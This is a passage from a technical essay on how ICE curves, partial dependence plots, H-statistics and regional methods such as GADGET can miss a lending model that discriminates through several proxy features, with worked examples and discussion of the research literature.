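where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this one became decisive. In the 11–0 election, five others must change sides, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election it is 1 for each of the winner's voters. For a minority applicant under the three-feature vote, one other feature must change before district becomes decisive, so district has a responsibility of 1/2. An ICE curve detects only features whose responsibility is 1.

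The dispute over unrealistic data also applies to this definition. Chockler and Halpern mention a version that rules out unreasonable hypothetical situations, such as one in which a perfectly accurate thrower misses. When the three features are perfect copies, every mixed combination is unrealistic, so an auditor who similarly excluded minority applicants living in the other district would have nothing left to test.

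Training alone is unlikely to produce this exact model. If a decision tree can separate the groups using the district, splitting on the other two features would not improve the separation. A lender might still arrive at the model by buying three scores, each built on a different feature, and going with the majority. Someone who knew that auditors would use ICE curves could also build it deliberately.

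### Copies that sometimes disagree

Real features are rarely perfect copies. Suppose each of the three matches Z with probability q, and the errors are independent. District then decides the vote only when school and language disagree. That requires one of them to match Z and the other not to, which can happen in two ways, so the share of applicants whose district curve moves is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

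The vote recovers Z when all three features match it, or exactly two do:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

| Each copy matches Z | District curve moves | Vote recovers Z |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 32% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 18% | 97.2% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 99.97% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

As the features become better proxies, the model discriminates more accurately and fewer curves move.

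The PD plots also understate the problem. Whenever changing the district from 0 to 1 alters the decision, it turns an approval into a refusal, so no effects cancel in the average. At q = 0.95, each feature's PD plot therefore rises by 0.095. The lender refuses 99.3% of minority applicants and 0.7% of the others, a difference of almost 0.99. The three PD effects add up to 0.285, less than a third of the gap that the three features create together.

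Adding more copies makes the curves even rarer. With five features, district is decisive only if the other four split evenly, which happens in 6q²(1 − q)² of cases. At q = 0.95, that is 1.4% of applicants, falling to 0.2% with seven features. Datasets with many columns about the same neighbourhood could come close to this.

The features' errors may not be independent. In the three-feature vote, a feature's curve moves only for applicants on whom the other two features disagree. If school and language both depend on the same family history, they may each match Z 95% of the time but differ for only 1% of applicants. The district curve then moves for 1% of applicants, rather than the 9.5% expected if the errors were independent.

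The curves that move belong to people with mixed records, such as a minority applicant who lives in the other district. Each of these curves goes from 0 to 1, so ranking all the curves by how much they move would put them at the top. Judging the model by a sample of curves, their average, or the small number of people affected can be misleading.

### One model on three scales

An ordinary logistic regression can behave like the majority vote or look quite different from it, depending on which output the auditor plots. Let the three features be perfect copies again, and let the model predict the log-odds of default as

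−6 + 4(x1 + x2 + x3)

The lender refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is at least 0.5.

| Features equal to 1 | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | Approve |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | Approve |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | Refuse |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | Refuse |

Only the first and last rows describe real applicants. Changing one feature moves an applicant from the first row to the second, or from the fourth to the third. Neither change alters the decision, so the ICE curves for decisions are flat, as they were for the majority vote. The probability curves move by 0.117, although the two groups' probabilities differ by 0.995. On the log-odds scale, the same change moves the curve by 4, and the effects of the three features add up exactly to the total difference of 12.

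Flat curves for decisions also occur outside constructed examples. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) observes that in many kinds of data, changing one feature is extremely unlikely to change the classification.

A curve that is flat in probability is also flat in log-odds, because equal probabilities give equal log-odds. The two scales can differ only in how large a movement looks, whereas plotting decisions can hide the movement altogether. A model could also build the majority vote into its score, for example by predicting log-odds of −6 when at most one feature is 1 and +6 otherwise. Its curves would be flat in probability, log-odds and decisions.

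Many programs would divide the weight evenly between the three features, as here. When the features are identical in the data, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, but these programs also discourage large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. Three weights of 4 have a sum of squares of 48, while a single weight of 12 has 144, so the even split has the smaller penalty. The two models are still easy to tell apart by their curves, because if all the weight were on district, changing it would take the probability from 0.002 to 0.998 and reverse the decision.

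Spreading the weight over more copies makes each one look less important. With six copies at a weight of 2 each, changing one raises a probability of 0.002 to only 0.018. With twelve copies at a weight of 1 each, it rises to only 0.007. An auditor who ignored movements below 0.05 would dismiss every feature, although together they separate the groups almost completely. Movements of 2 and 1 are still easy to see on the log-odds scale, but even there, a threshold set for a model with three copies could fail for one with twelve.

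Larger weights can make a single change move the log-odds more but the probability less. If the three-copy model used −15 + 10(x1 + x2 + x3), one change would move the log-odds by 10 but the probability by less than 0.01. An auditor who receives probabilities can convert them to log-odds only if the lender supplies enough digits. A probability rounded to 0.00 corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity, so the auditor can't calculate the movement.

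Log-odds are not always the better scale. If a lender's decision threshold is 0.5, moving an applicant's predicted probability from 0.002 to 0.119 doesn't change the decision, and the large change in log-odds could exaggerate the harm to that person. Log-odds are more useful for finding out whether the model relies on a feature, while probabilities or decisions are more useful for judging how that reliance affects an applicant. An auditor should check the log-odds before drawing conclusions from probabilities or decisions.

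### Why some curve must move somewhere

The majority vote has flat curves for every real applicant, but not for every possible one. For someone with district 1, school 0 and language 0, changing the school leads to a refusal. Any model whose output varies has a single-feature curve that isn't flat somewhere in the full space of possible feature combinations.

To prove it, take any two points in that space:

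a = (a1, a2, …, ad) and b = (b1, b2, …, bd)

Replace the first value of a with the first value of b, then do the same for the second, and continue to the last:

(a1, a2, …, ad) → (b1, a2, …, ad) → (b1, b2, …, ad) → … → (b1, b2, …, bd)

Each arrow changes at most one feature, so both of its ends lie on a single ICE curve. That curve is flat by assumption, so the output is the same at both ends of every arrow, and therefore at a and b. Since a and b could be any two points, the model gives the same output everywhere.

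The proof covers features with any number of values, and it also gives an auditor a way to find a curve that is not flat. If two real applicants have different outputs, the auditor can start from one applicant and change the features to the other's values one at a time. At least one of the d steps must change the output. For the majority vote, the path from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) passes through (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). The outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the second step changes the decision. That step starts from (1,0,0), a combination that no applicant has.

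The walk shows that the model relies on the feature changed at the second step, but not that this feature is more important than the others. The second step is decisive in whatever order the features are changed, so an auditor who changed language second would blame language instead of school.

ICE curves miss the majority vote because they start only from real rows and change only one feature. Removing either restriction would reveal it. Datta, Sen and Zick remove the second by measuring the influence of a set of inputs, since a set can matter when none of its members does alone. Starting from points other than real rows would keep the simplicity of changing one feature at a time.

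Theoretical computer science has a stronger version of the result for models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. The sensitivity of such a model, s, is the largest number of single features that would each change the output from the same starting point. Its block sensitivity, bs, is the largest number of separate groups of features that would each do so when the whole group flips. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

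bs ≤ s⁴

A model that responds to many separate groups of features at one input must therefore respond to a fair number of single features at some input, though not necessarily the same one. At (0,0,0), for example, flipping any single feature leaves the majority vote unchanged, but flipping district and school together changes it. At (1,0,0), flipping either school or language alone changes it. Huang's bound gives no guarantee about real applicants, because it compares the largest values over all possible combinations of feature values, including those that never occur.

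Another result in the same paper helps explain why auditors may find so few real counterparts. Two combinations are neighbours if they differ in exactly one feature. With n yes-or-no features, half of the 2ⁿ combinations can occur in the data without any two of them being neighbours. The town with two districts and two kinds of school is an example if Z is recorded as a third column. Four of the eight combinations occur, and each differs from every other in two columns. Huang proves that if more than half occur, at least one has √n or more neighbours that also occur. With nine features, 256 of the 512 combinations can occur with no neighbours among them, but if 257 occur, at least one must have three or more.

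Real data with many columns usually contain far fewer than half of the possible combinations of feature values. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* tried a measure that counts pairs of data points that differ in only one feature and have different outcomes. The measure was zero for every feature because the paper's dataset contained no such pairs. ICE curves avoid this failure by creating the missing neighbour artificially.

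### The objection from sensitivity analysis

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how uncertain inputs affect a model's output, have long argued about the same weakness. The common procedure is to set every input to a central value, then move each one up and down in turn while the others stay at their central values. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) reports that most non-specialists still take "sensitivity analysis" to mean little more than this.

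*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) offered a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains the argument with a cube. If three inputs are each scaled to run from 0 to 1 and start at the centre, moving one of them by up to a half can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. All the points lie within a sphere that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, leaving more than 99.75% unexplored. In a short summary for general readers, Saltelli (2016) describes a model tested this way as "chained to the centre" of its inputs.

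If anything, this figure overstates how much the procedure explores. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out that the procedure covers only a cross inside the sphere, which is much smaller. But volume isn't a very good measure of the problem, because any finite set of points, however well chosen, has zero volume. The more serious defect is that the procedure never changes inputs together, so it cannot detect interactions between them. Saltelli and colleagues accept it only for models known to be linear. The logistic regression above is linear on the log-odds scale, so three single-feature changes to one applicant are enough to recover the whole model from its log-odds, though the same changes reveal nothing if we see only its decisions.

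Saltelli and colleagues list sensible reasons for changing one input at a time: moving several makes a model more likely to crash, modellers trust their central values, and the result is easy to interpret because only one input could have caused it. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) supports the last reason, but only at the point where the input was changed. Likewise, if an ICE curve moves, the feature being varied caused the change, but this is guaranteed only for the values at which the other features were held.

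ICE curves avoid part of the criticism because they start from every applicant rather than from one central point. Saltelli and colleagues class the method of Morris as global for the same reason, since it changes one input at a time but from many locations. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) recommends a "radial" design, in which the analyst picks a random point, takes one step in each input from that point, and repeats the process from other random points. It describes the ordinary one-at-a-time procedure as a radial design with a single starting point. ICE curves for all the features resemble a radial design, except that their starting points are real rows of data.

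How much it helps to draw curves for many rows depends on how varied the rows are. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations. Changing one feature at a time from a single row reaches ten other combinations, so the curves for that row cover only 11 of the 1,024.

| Starting points | Combinations covered, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| One central case | 11 |
| 1,000 applicants, ten independent features | Almost certainly all |
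| Any number of applicants, ten perfect copies | 22 |

In the second case, each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chance that a particular combination is more than one step from all 1,000 applicants is then about 1 in 50,000. In the third case, every applicant is either all 0s or all 1s, so a million applicants cover no more combinations than one of each kind would. The objection therefore doesn't hold for ICE curves when the features vary independently, but it applies almost fully when the features copy each other, as proxies do.

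### Starting from random combinations

Goldstein and colleagues suggested that ICE curves could also start from random combinations of feature values, to explore other parts of the feature space, but they didn't try it. This works well for the three-feature majority vote. If school and language are drawn independently and each value is equally likely, the two disagree half the time, so half of the district curves move, compared with none when the curves start from real applicants. With eleven copies, real applicants again produce only flat curves, but about a quarter of the curves from random combinations would move.

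But random starting points can also do worse than real applicants. Suppose a model refuses applicants only if ten features, each a perfect copy of minority status, are all 1. Every minority applicant's curves move, because changing any one of the ten features reverses the decision. From a random combination, the district curve moves only if the other nine features are all 1, which has a probability of 1 in 512. An auditor who used a small sample of random combinations would probably miss the model's reliance on these features, which a single refused applicant could have revealed.

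The two main objections to ICE curves conflict here. Saltelli recommends spreading points as evenly as possible over all combinations of inputs, which makes sense for a physical model whose inputs can vary independently. For a lender's classifier, most of those points would be applicants who could never exist, and Hooker and Mentch warn against testing on such cases. Any model that isn't constant also has a curve that changes somewhere, so a flexible classifier will probably respond to almost every feature if the auditor tries enough strange combinations, whether or not the feature affects real decisions.

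It makes sense to test real applicants first and then use random combinations to search for leads. If district curves are flat for every applicant but move for half of the random combinations, district matters when other features take values that they don't take in the data. The auditor then needs to find out which features those are and whether they copy district. More random changes to district alone won't answer this because, as *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) explains, randomly changing one feature doesn't cleanly separate its effect from that of related proxies. The auditor has to change the other features as well.

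## Whether changing features together or splitting the data repairs the gap

Some repairs keep the single-feature curves and sort them into groups, while others change several features at once. A hard test for both is a classifier that takes the majority vote of three perfect copies of minority status. It refuses every minority applicant and no one else, yet every real applicant's ICE curves are flat.

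### Colouring and clustering the curves

Goldstein and colleagues suggest colouring each curve by the applicant's value of a second feature, using one colour per category or shades from light to dark for a numeric feature. This works well for the exclusive-or model, in which the lender refuses applicants with exactly one of two features equal to 1. If we colour the district curves by school, all the rising curves have one colour and all the falling curves have the other.

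For the majority vote, the same colouring gives two flat lines, one at 0 for state schools and one at 1 for church schools. A model that used school and ignored district would produce the same picture. The auditor also has to guess which feature to colour by, and 50 features give 2,450 possible pairs of plotted and colouring features.

VINE, the method from Britton, makes this choice automatically. It handles each feature as follows:

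1. Compute the ICE curves and cluster those with similar slopes.
2. For each cluster, find the single split on one feature that best separates its members from everyone else.
3. Merge clusters whose splits are nearly the same.
4. Draw the average curve of each remaining cluster and label it with its split.

In a model of bicycle rentals, VINE separated working days, which had morning and evening peaks, from weekends and holidays, which had much weaker ones. Britton also tested how well predictions could be rebuilt from plots, and the cluster averages beat PD plots on all three datasets and individual ICE curves on two. Britton suspects that averaging within a cluster smooths out unstable predictions. But a cluster's curve can describe cases that don't exist. One showed unusually low rentals when the season was spring and the month was between July and December. Britton considers this a useful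 sign that two columns in the data overlap, and suggests dropping one.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) argue in *REPID* that VINE's clusters can mislead. They simulated 500 observations from a formula in which the slope for x2 is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on the yes-or-no feature x3 and on whether x1 is positive. With two clusters, VINE correctly separated the curves by x3, which has the stronger influence on the slope. With five clusters, which were then merged into three, two of the three still mixed curves of clearly different shapes. The user has to choose the number of clusters without knowing which number is right, and because VINE finds a separate split for each cluster, the labels can overlap.

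For the majority vote, the analysis stops before this problem arises. All the curves have a slope of 0, so they form a single cluster and there are no differences in slope to explain.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measure interactions with joint PD plots. A joint PD plot sets two features to chosen values for every applicant and averages the predictions. If the features don't interact, it equals the sum of their two single PD plots, once each plot has been shifted to average zero over the data. The H-statistic measures the departure from this sum:

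H²_jk = Σ_i [F_jk(x_ij, x_ik) − F_j(x_ij) − F_k(x_ik)]² / Σ_i F_jk(x_ij, x_ik)²

Here F_j and F_k are the single PD plots, F_jk is the joint one, and the sums run over the applicants. Another version compares one feature with all the rest:

H²_j = Σ_i [F(x_i) − F_j(x_ij) − F_rest(x_i)]² / Σ_i F(x_i)²

F is the prediction itself, and F_rest is the partial dependence on every feature except j. For the majority vote, suppose half the rows are (0,0,0) and half are (1,1,1). After centring, the values are:

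| Quantity | Rows (0,0,0) | Rows (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| PD, district alone | 0 | 0 |
| PD, school alone | 0 | 0 |
| PD, district and school | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| PD, everything except district | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing district with the rest gives −0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 0 in the first group and 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, so H² is 0. For the pair, the numerator and denominator both average 0.25, so H² is 1. The pairwise version therefore detects the interaction that the ICE curves miss. It can because the joint PD plot changes two features at once, which is enough to change the outcome of a vote of three.

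Friedman and Popescu recommend first comparing each feature with the rest, then computing pairwise values only for features that show an interaction. An auditor who followed this advice would get zero for all three features and never compute the pairwise values that reveal the interaction. If each copy matches minority status only 95% of the time, H² is about 0.09 for district against the rest and 0.66 for district and school, so the pairwise value is still much easier to notice.

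The statistic can also miss an interaction. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least one of two perfect copies equal to 1. The joint PD plot is then −0.5 or 0.5 at the two combinations that occur, and each single plot is −0.25 or 0.25, so the single plots add up exactly to the joint plot and H² is 0. The model's interaction appears only at combinations that no applicant has, and the formula compares the plots only at real applicants' values. The ICE curves move for half the applicants in this model, so an auditor should check both H² and the ICE curves.

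The size of H is hard to interpret. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that no guideline defines a strong interaction and that H can exceed 1. Friedman and Popescu's three-feature version exceeds 1 here. It subtracts the three pairwise plots from the joint plot of all three features and adds back the three single-feature plots. The result is 0.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1 in the rows (1,1,1) and 1 in the rows (0,0,0). The numerator, the average square of these results, is 1, and the denominator is 0.25, so H² is 4.

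H can also be high when two features don't interact. If neither feature matters, the numerator and denominator are both tiny and, as *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) points out, their ratio can be large because it is unstable. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, saw this in a boosted tree model, where the two pairs with the highest H consisted entirely of irrelevant features and H failed to pick out the true interaction. Herbinger and colleagues prove that H also depends on the features' separate effects. In their simulation, shrinking one feature's own effect raised its H, although its interaction hadn't changed.

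Friedman and Popescu offer a way to judge whether an H value is large. They fit a model without interactions, use it to generate artificial datasets, retrain the full model on each one and record the H values that arise by chance. In a simulation with 100 features, 92 of them irrelevant, this procedure correctly identified a three-way interaction. But it requires the training data and the training method, which an outside auditor may not have. Without them, the auditor can still calculate H from the model's predictions. Mayer's *Package 'hstats'* provides software that does this for single features, pairs and triples.

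### Splitting the data into regions

Regional methods look for groups of applicants whose curves have the same shape. REPID does this for one feature at a time. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, extend it to several features in a method called GADGET. Unlike VINE, both methods use a decision tree, so the groups never overlap and each has a simple description. With ICE curves, the algorithm works like this:

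1. Choose the features whose curves should become more alike, and the features on which the tree may split.
2. Centre each ICE curve by subtracting its own average height.
3. At every grid value, square each curve's distance from the average curve. Add these squares over all curves and grid values.
4. Try every possible split of the applicants into two groups, and repeat steps 2 and 3 within each group.
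5. Keep the split that gives the smallest total over both groups and all the chosen features.
6. Split the resulting groups in the same way, until they are too small, the tree is too deep or the improvement is too slight.

We can check this with the four loan applicants from the first example. Changing the postcode from north to south lowers Ana's prediction by 0.3, Ben's and Cara's by 0.2 and Dev's by 0.1. After centring, their curves start at 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 and end at the negatives of those values. Ana and Dev are each 0.05 away from the average curve at both ends, so the total squared distance is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. Separating Ana from the rest by income reduces it to 0.0033. Then separating Dev from Ben and Cara reduces it to 0.

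In the simulation that caused trouble for VINE, REPID split first on x3 and then on x1, and these splits removed 97.5% of the variation between centred curves. REPID also ranks features by the share of this variation their splits remove, which was 83.5% for x3 and 14% for x1.

For the majority vote, all the centred curves are the same flat line, so the total is 0 before any split and the algorithm has nothing to reduce. GADGET can also use the local differences from ALE plots, but these are all 0 too.

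The search can still fail when the copies are imperfect, even though imperfect copies create some variation. A district curve moves only when school and language disagree. If each copy matches minority status 95% of the time, they disagree for 9.5% of applicants from state schools and 9.5% of those from church schools. Splitting on school therefore removes none of the variation, and neither does splitting on language. Splitting on one and then the other would isolate the curves that move, but the algorithm evaluates one split at a time, so it would make the first split only if the sample happened to be imbalanced.

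### A permutation test for interactions

GADGET includes a procedure called PINT for deciding which features interact. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases, refits the model, and measures how much each feature's centred curves vary. Shuffling destroys any relationship with the outcome but preserves the correlations between features, so the variation in the refitted model comes from noise and correlation. After many repetitions, PINT keeps a feature only if its curves vary more in the original model than in, say, 95% of the refitted ones. Herbinger and colleagues call it a detection procedure, not a formal test, because shuffled outcomes represent only one of many ways interactions could be absent.

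In a simulation with no real effects, PINT flagged each feature about 5% of the time, as intended. In another, x1 interacted with x2, and x3 was nearly a copy of x2. PINT kept x1 and x2 but rejected x3, whereas GADGET without PINT also split on x3.

Rejecting x3 could be a mistake for an auditor, because the model may still rely on the near-copy. PINT also can't flag any feature in the majority vote, because the vote's curves don't vary and zero can't exceed any threshold. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first discarded the 27 whose curves differed least, then used PINT to cut the remaining 30 to 12. The first step alone would discard all three copies.

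Strong correlation can also make GADGET split the data on the wrong feature. Herbinger and colleagues trained neural networks on data where the slope for x1 depended on the sign of x3. When the correlation between x1 and x3 was 0.9, GADGET with ICE curves chose the wrong feature for its first split in 30% of the repetitions, while GADGET with ALE always chose the right one. An auditor should therefore prefer the ALE version for correlated features, although it doesn't help when one feature is an exact copy of another.

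### What GADGET found in the COMPAS data

Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to data on 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. The news organization ProPublica had collected the data to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The researchers trained a support vector machine to predict whether the COMPAS score for violent reoffending was high or low. The model's inputs were age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony, ethnicity and gender.

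On average, predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American defendants than for Caucasian ones. The ICE curves varied widely, and PINT flagged all five features. GADGET split the data first on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes. Splitting the data into these four groups removed 86% of the variation between curves.

Ethnicity and gender had small effects for older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many, but larger effects for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few. An auditor who read only the PD plot for ethnicity would have underestimated its effect in the latter two groups. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that makes its predictions harsher for some defendants.

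Part of this pattern could come from the probability scale. Young defendants with many prior crimes have a high predicted risk, and older defendants with few prior crimes have a low one, so the same change in log-odds would move their probabilities less than it would move probabilities near 50%. Repeating the analysis in log-odds would help settle this.

The example is also easier than a search for proxies, because ethnicity was an input, the features weren't strongly correlated, and the ICE curves for ethnicity already showed the model's reliance on it. GADGET added a description of the people most affected. Herbinger and colleagues point out that they examined their own model of the COMPAS scores, so their results don't show how COMPAS itself works.

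### Models built from regional curves

A lender could also replace the classifier with one that is easier to interpret. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes such a model, called CALM. An ordinary additive model gives each feature one curve and adds up the curves' values. CALM can give a feature several curves and chooses between them using simple conditions on other features. For example, it can use one curve for the hour of the day on working days and another on days off.

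CALM finds these conditions by training a flexible reference model and splitting that model's centred ICE curves, much as REPID does. It then fits new curves to the data. On 24 datasets, CALM never did worse than the standard additive model used for comparison, and it closed about a third of the gap to XGBoost, a boosted tree model. It added only about eight curves per dataset.

If the reference model were the majority vote, the flat curves would provide no reason to split, and CALM would remain an ordinary additive model. This would still help, because an additive model that gives different predictions for (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) must have at least one feature whose curve isn't flat, so its curves would show the reliance. But they would describe only the replacement model, not the original classifier.

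A CALM plot can show a flat curve for district even though changing the district could alter the prediction, because district may determine which income curve applies. CALM uses dotted vertical lines to mark where the prediction can jump this way, and an auditor who ignored them would miss the classifier's reliance on district.

### Changing the copies together

The direct remedy for the majority vote is to change all three copies at once. Goldstein and colleagues concentrate on single features, but their algorithm also works for a set. For a group of features G, the prediction for applicant i becomes

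f(g, x_rest^(i))

where g is a whole combination of values for the group, and x_rest^(i) contains the applicant's other features. To keep the combination realistic, the auditor can copy g from another real applicant.

In the majority vote, only the combinations (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) occur. Replacing the first with the second turns a refusal into an approval, and the reverse change turns an approval into a refusal. Changing the features together therefore reveals the reliance that single changes miss. It also answers the objection that the curves evaluate the model where it has no data, because both combinations describe real applicants.

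Changing the features together also closes the gap when the copies are imperfect. When each copy matches minority status 95% of the time, the three single-feature PD plots rise by a total of 0.285. Setting all three features to 0 for everyone and then to 1 changes the average decision by 1.

Changing all the copies together also solves the problem of diluted weights. In the logistic regression, changing one copy moved the probability by 0.117 when there were three copies and by less than 0.01 when there were twelve. Changing all of them moved it by 0.995 in both cases, so the auditor doesn't need a different threshold for each number of copies.

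Changing the three features together can still involve some extrapolation. If they also correlate with income, changing them while holding income at 80 may produce an applicant unlike any in the data. The auditor could add income to the group, but the response would then include the effect of income itself. It makes sense to keep the group small and check whether the altered applicants resemble real ones.

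### Choosing the group and reading its response

Changing features together requires someone to decide which ones to group. Grouping strongly correlated features would find the three copies, but it would miss the pair in the exclusive-or model, where district and school are uncorrelated even though together they determine minority status.

An auditor who groups the right features can still miss the model's response by changing them in the wrong way. In the exclusive-or model, the output stays at 0 when both features move from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 when they move from (0,1) to (1,0). An auditor who tried only these two changes would see no response, although changing either feature alone reverses every decision. A grouped test should therefore cover all the combinations that occur in the data and supplement the single-feature curves.

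A response from the group doesn't show which member the model uses. With perfect copies, the following models respond identically when all three features change:

| Model refuses if | All three change | District alone | School alone | Language alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District is 1 | Decision flips | Decision flips | Flat | Flat |
| School is 1 | Decision flips | Flat | Decision flips | Flat |
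| At least two are 1 | Decision flips | Flat | Flat | Flat |

The single-feature curves distinguish the three models, but only by using combinations of feature values that no applicant has, so the objection to extrapolation applies again when the auditor asks which feature is responsible. The grouped response may be enough to tell whether the lender treats the two groups differently, but not to tell which feature the lender must remove.

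Changing large groups of features together makes the test less informative. Changing every feature at once turns one applicant into another, so the output changes for any model that doesn't give every applicant the same output. Changing postcode and repayment history together will probably change the prediction of any sensible credit model.

### The cost of trying every group

An auditor who can't choose a group could try them all, but the number grows quickly. Suppose a model has 50 features, and the auditor tests 20 values of each on 1,000 applicants:

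| Search | Groups | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 50 | 1 million |
| All pairs | 1,225 | 490 million |
| All triples | 19,600 | about 157 billion |
| One chosen group, 20 observed combinations | 1 | 20,000 |

Most of the computation for pairs and triples comes from testing every combination of values. Testing only 20 observed combinations per group would reduce the total for all triples to 392 million predictions. But triples may not be enough, because a classifier could use a majority vote of many copies. A vote of three perfect copies changes when any two of them change, but a vote of eleven changes only when six do, and 50 features contain 15,890,700 groups of six.

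A faster algorithm has removed much of the computing time for tree ensembles. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (*WOODELF++*, 2026) tested it on a model of 100 trees and fraud data with 472,432 rows and 397 features. Computing joint PD plots for all pairs of features, with five values per feature, took 19 seconds. They estimate that scikit-learn's standard method would take 35 days. FastPD, an earlier specialized method, took 130 seconds after they adapted it to the task.

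The speed gain is much larger when feature groups of every size are included. The algorithm took less than five minutes to calculate all the nonzero interaction values for every row, while FastPD would need an estimated 2.9 million years. The algorithm works through the trees one path at a time. A path with six splits involves at most six features, so it can produce at most 64 groups, and features that never share a path have no interaction to calculate.

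The interaction values start from the average prediction and add what each group contributes beyond its smaller subgroups. If the majority vote were a single tree, the values for a refused applicant would be:

- 0.5 for the average prediction
- 0 for each single feature
- 0.5 for each of the three pairs
- −1 for all three features together

These add up to 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, which is the applicant's output. The zeros agree with the flat curves, and the other values show which features work together, so an auditor could search for large interaction values without choosing a group in advance.

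Wettenstein and colleagues also fix gaps in the grid. A tree's prediction can change only where the tree splits, so they plot every split value. For one feature in the fraud data, 66 split values reproduced the exact shape of the partial dependence plot, while 100 evenly spaced values missed some of its jumps.

This speed depends on access to the trees, so it doesn't help an auditor who can only submit applications and see the results. The interaction values also average over artificial combinations, as PD plots do, so the extrapolation objection still applies. And they describe the sum of the trees' outputs, so they don't cover a vote taken outside the trees, such as when a lender trains three separate models and refuses an applicant whenever two of them recommend refusal. Each model could depend on a different copy and show no interaction, so the auditor would still have to change the copies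 together and look at the final decision.

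## Whether an auditor who does not know the proxy would find it

Changing district, school and language together exposes the majority vote, but only an auditor who already suspects those three features would think to try it. Outside auditors often start with a finished model, without knowing which features to suspect. Two studies from 2022 examined whether explanations reveal a problem that nobody has pointed out, though they used image classifiers and methods other than ICE curves.

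### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds so that they would know what each model had learned. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so a model could recognise that class from the tag instead of the bones. Their other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

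To test whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They then counted how often the model switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if the rate was below 10% for every signal and class.

They then tested three kinds of explanation:

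- Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to a prediction.
- Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user supplies as a set of example images.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The researchers scored heatmaps by their similarity to the signal's true location, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. For spurious models given images with the tag, similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the method and dataset. For the blur, it was only 0.13 to 0.35. The heatmaps also gave false positives, scoring 0.41 to 0.81 on images with the tag even for normal models, which ignored it.

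Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms on normal models. But it did not reliably detect the blur, even when they tested for it. Testing only medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. Training point ranking could reveal a signal only if the user chose to inspect an image that contained it.

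The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median answers for spurious models.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
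|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. The explanations may still have had some effect on the others. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave normal models a median rating of 4 and spurious models a median of 3. But a 3 is in the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the model.

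### Information that people do not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. One score compares heatmaps from spurious and normal models on images without the signal, and a high value is supposed to mean that users would notice nothing wrong. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heatmaps, which scored 0.991, and heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.996, so the score barely separates a perfect explanation from a useless one.

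Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the explanation method, signal and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

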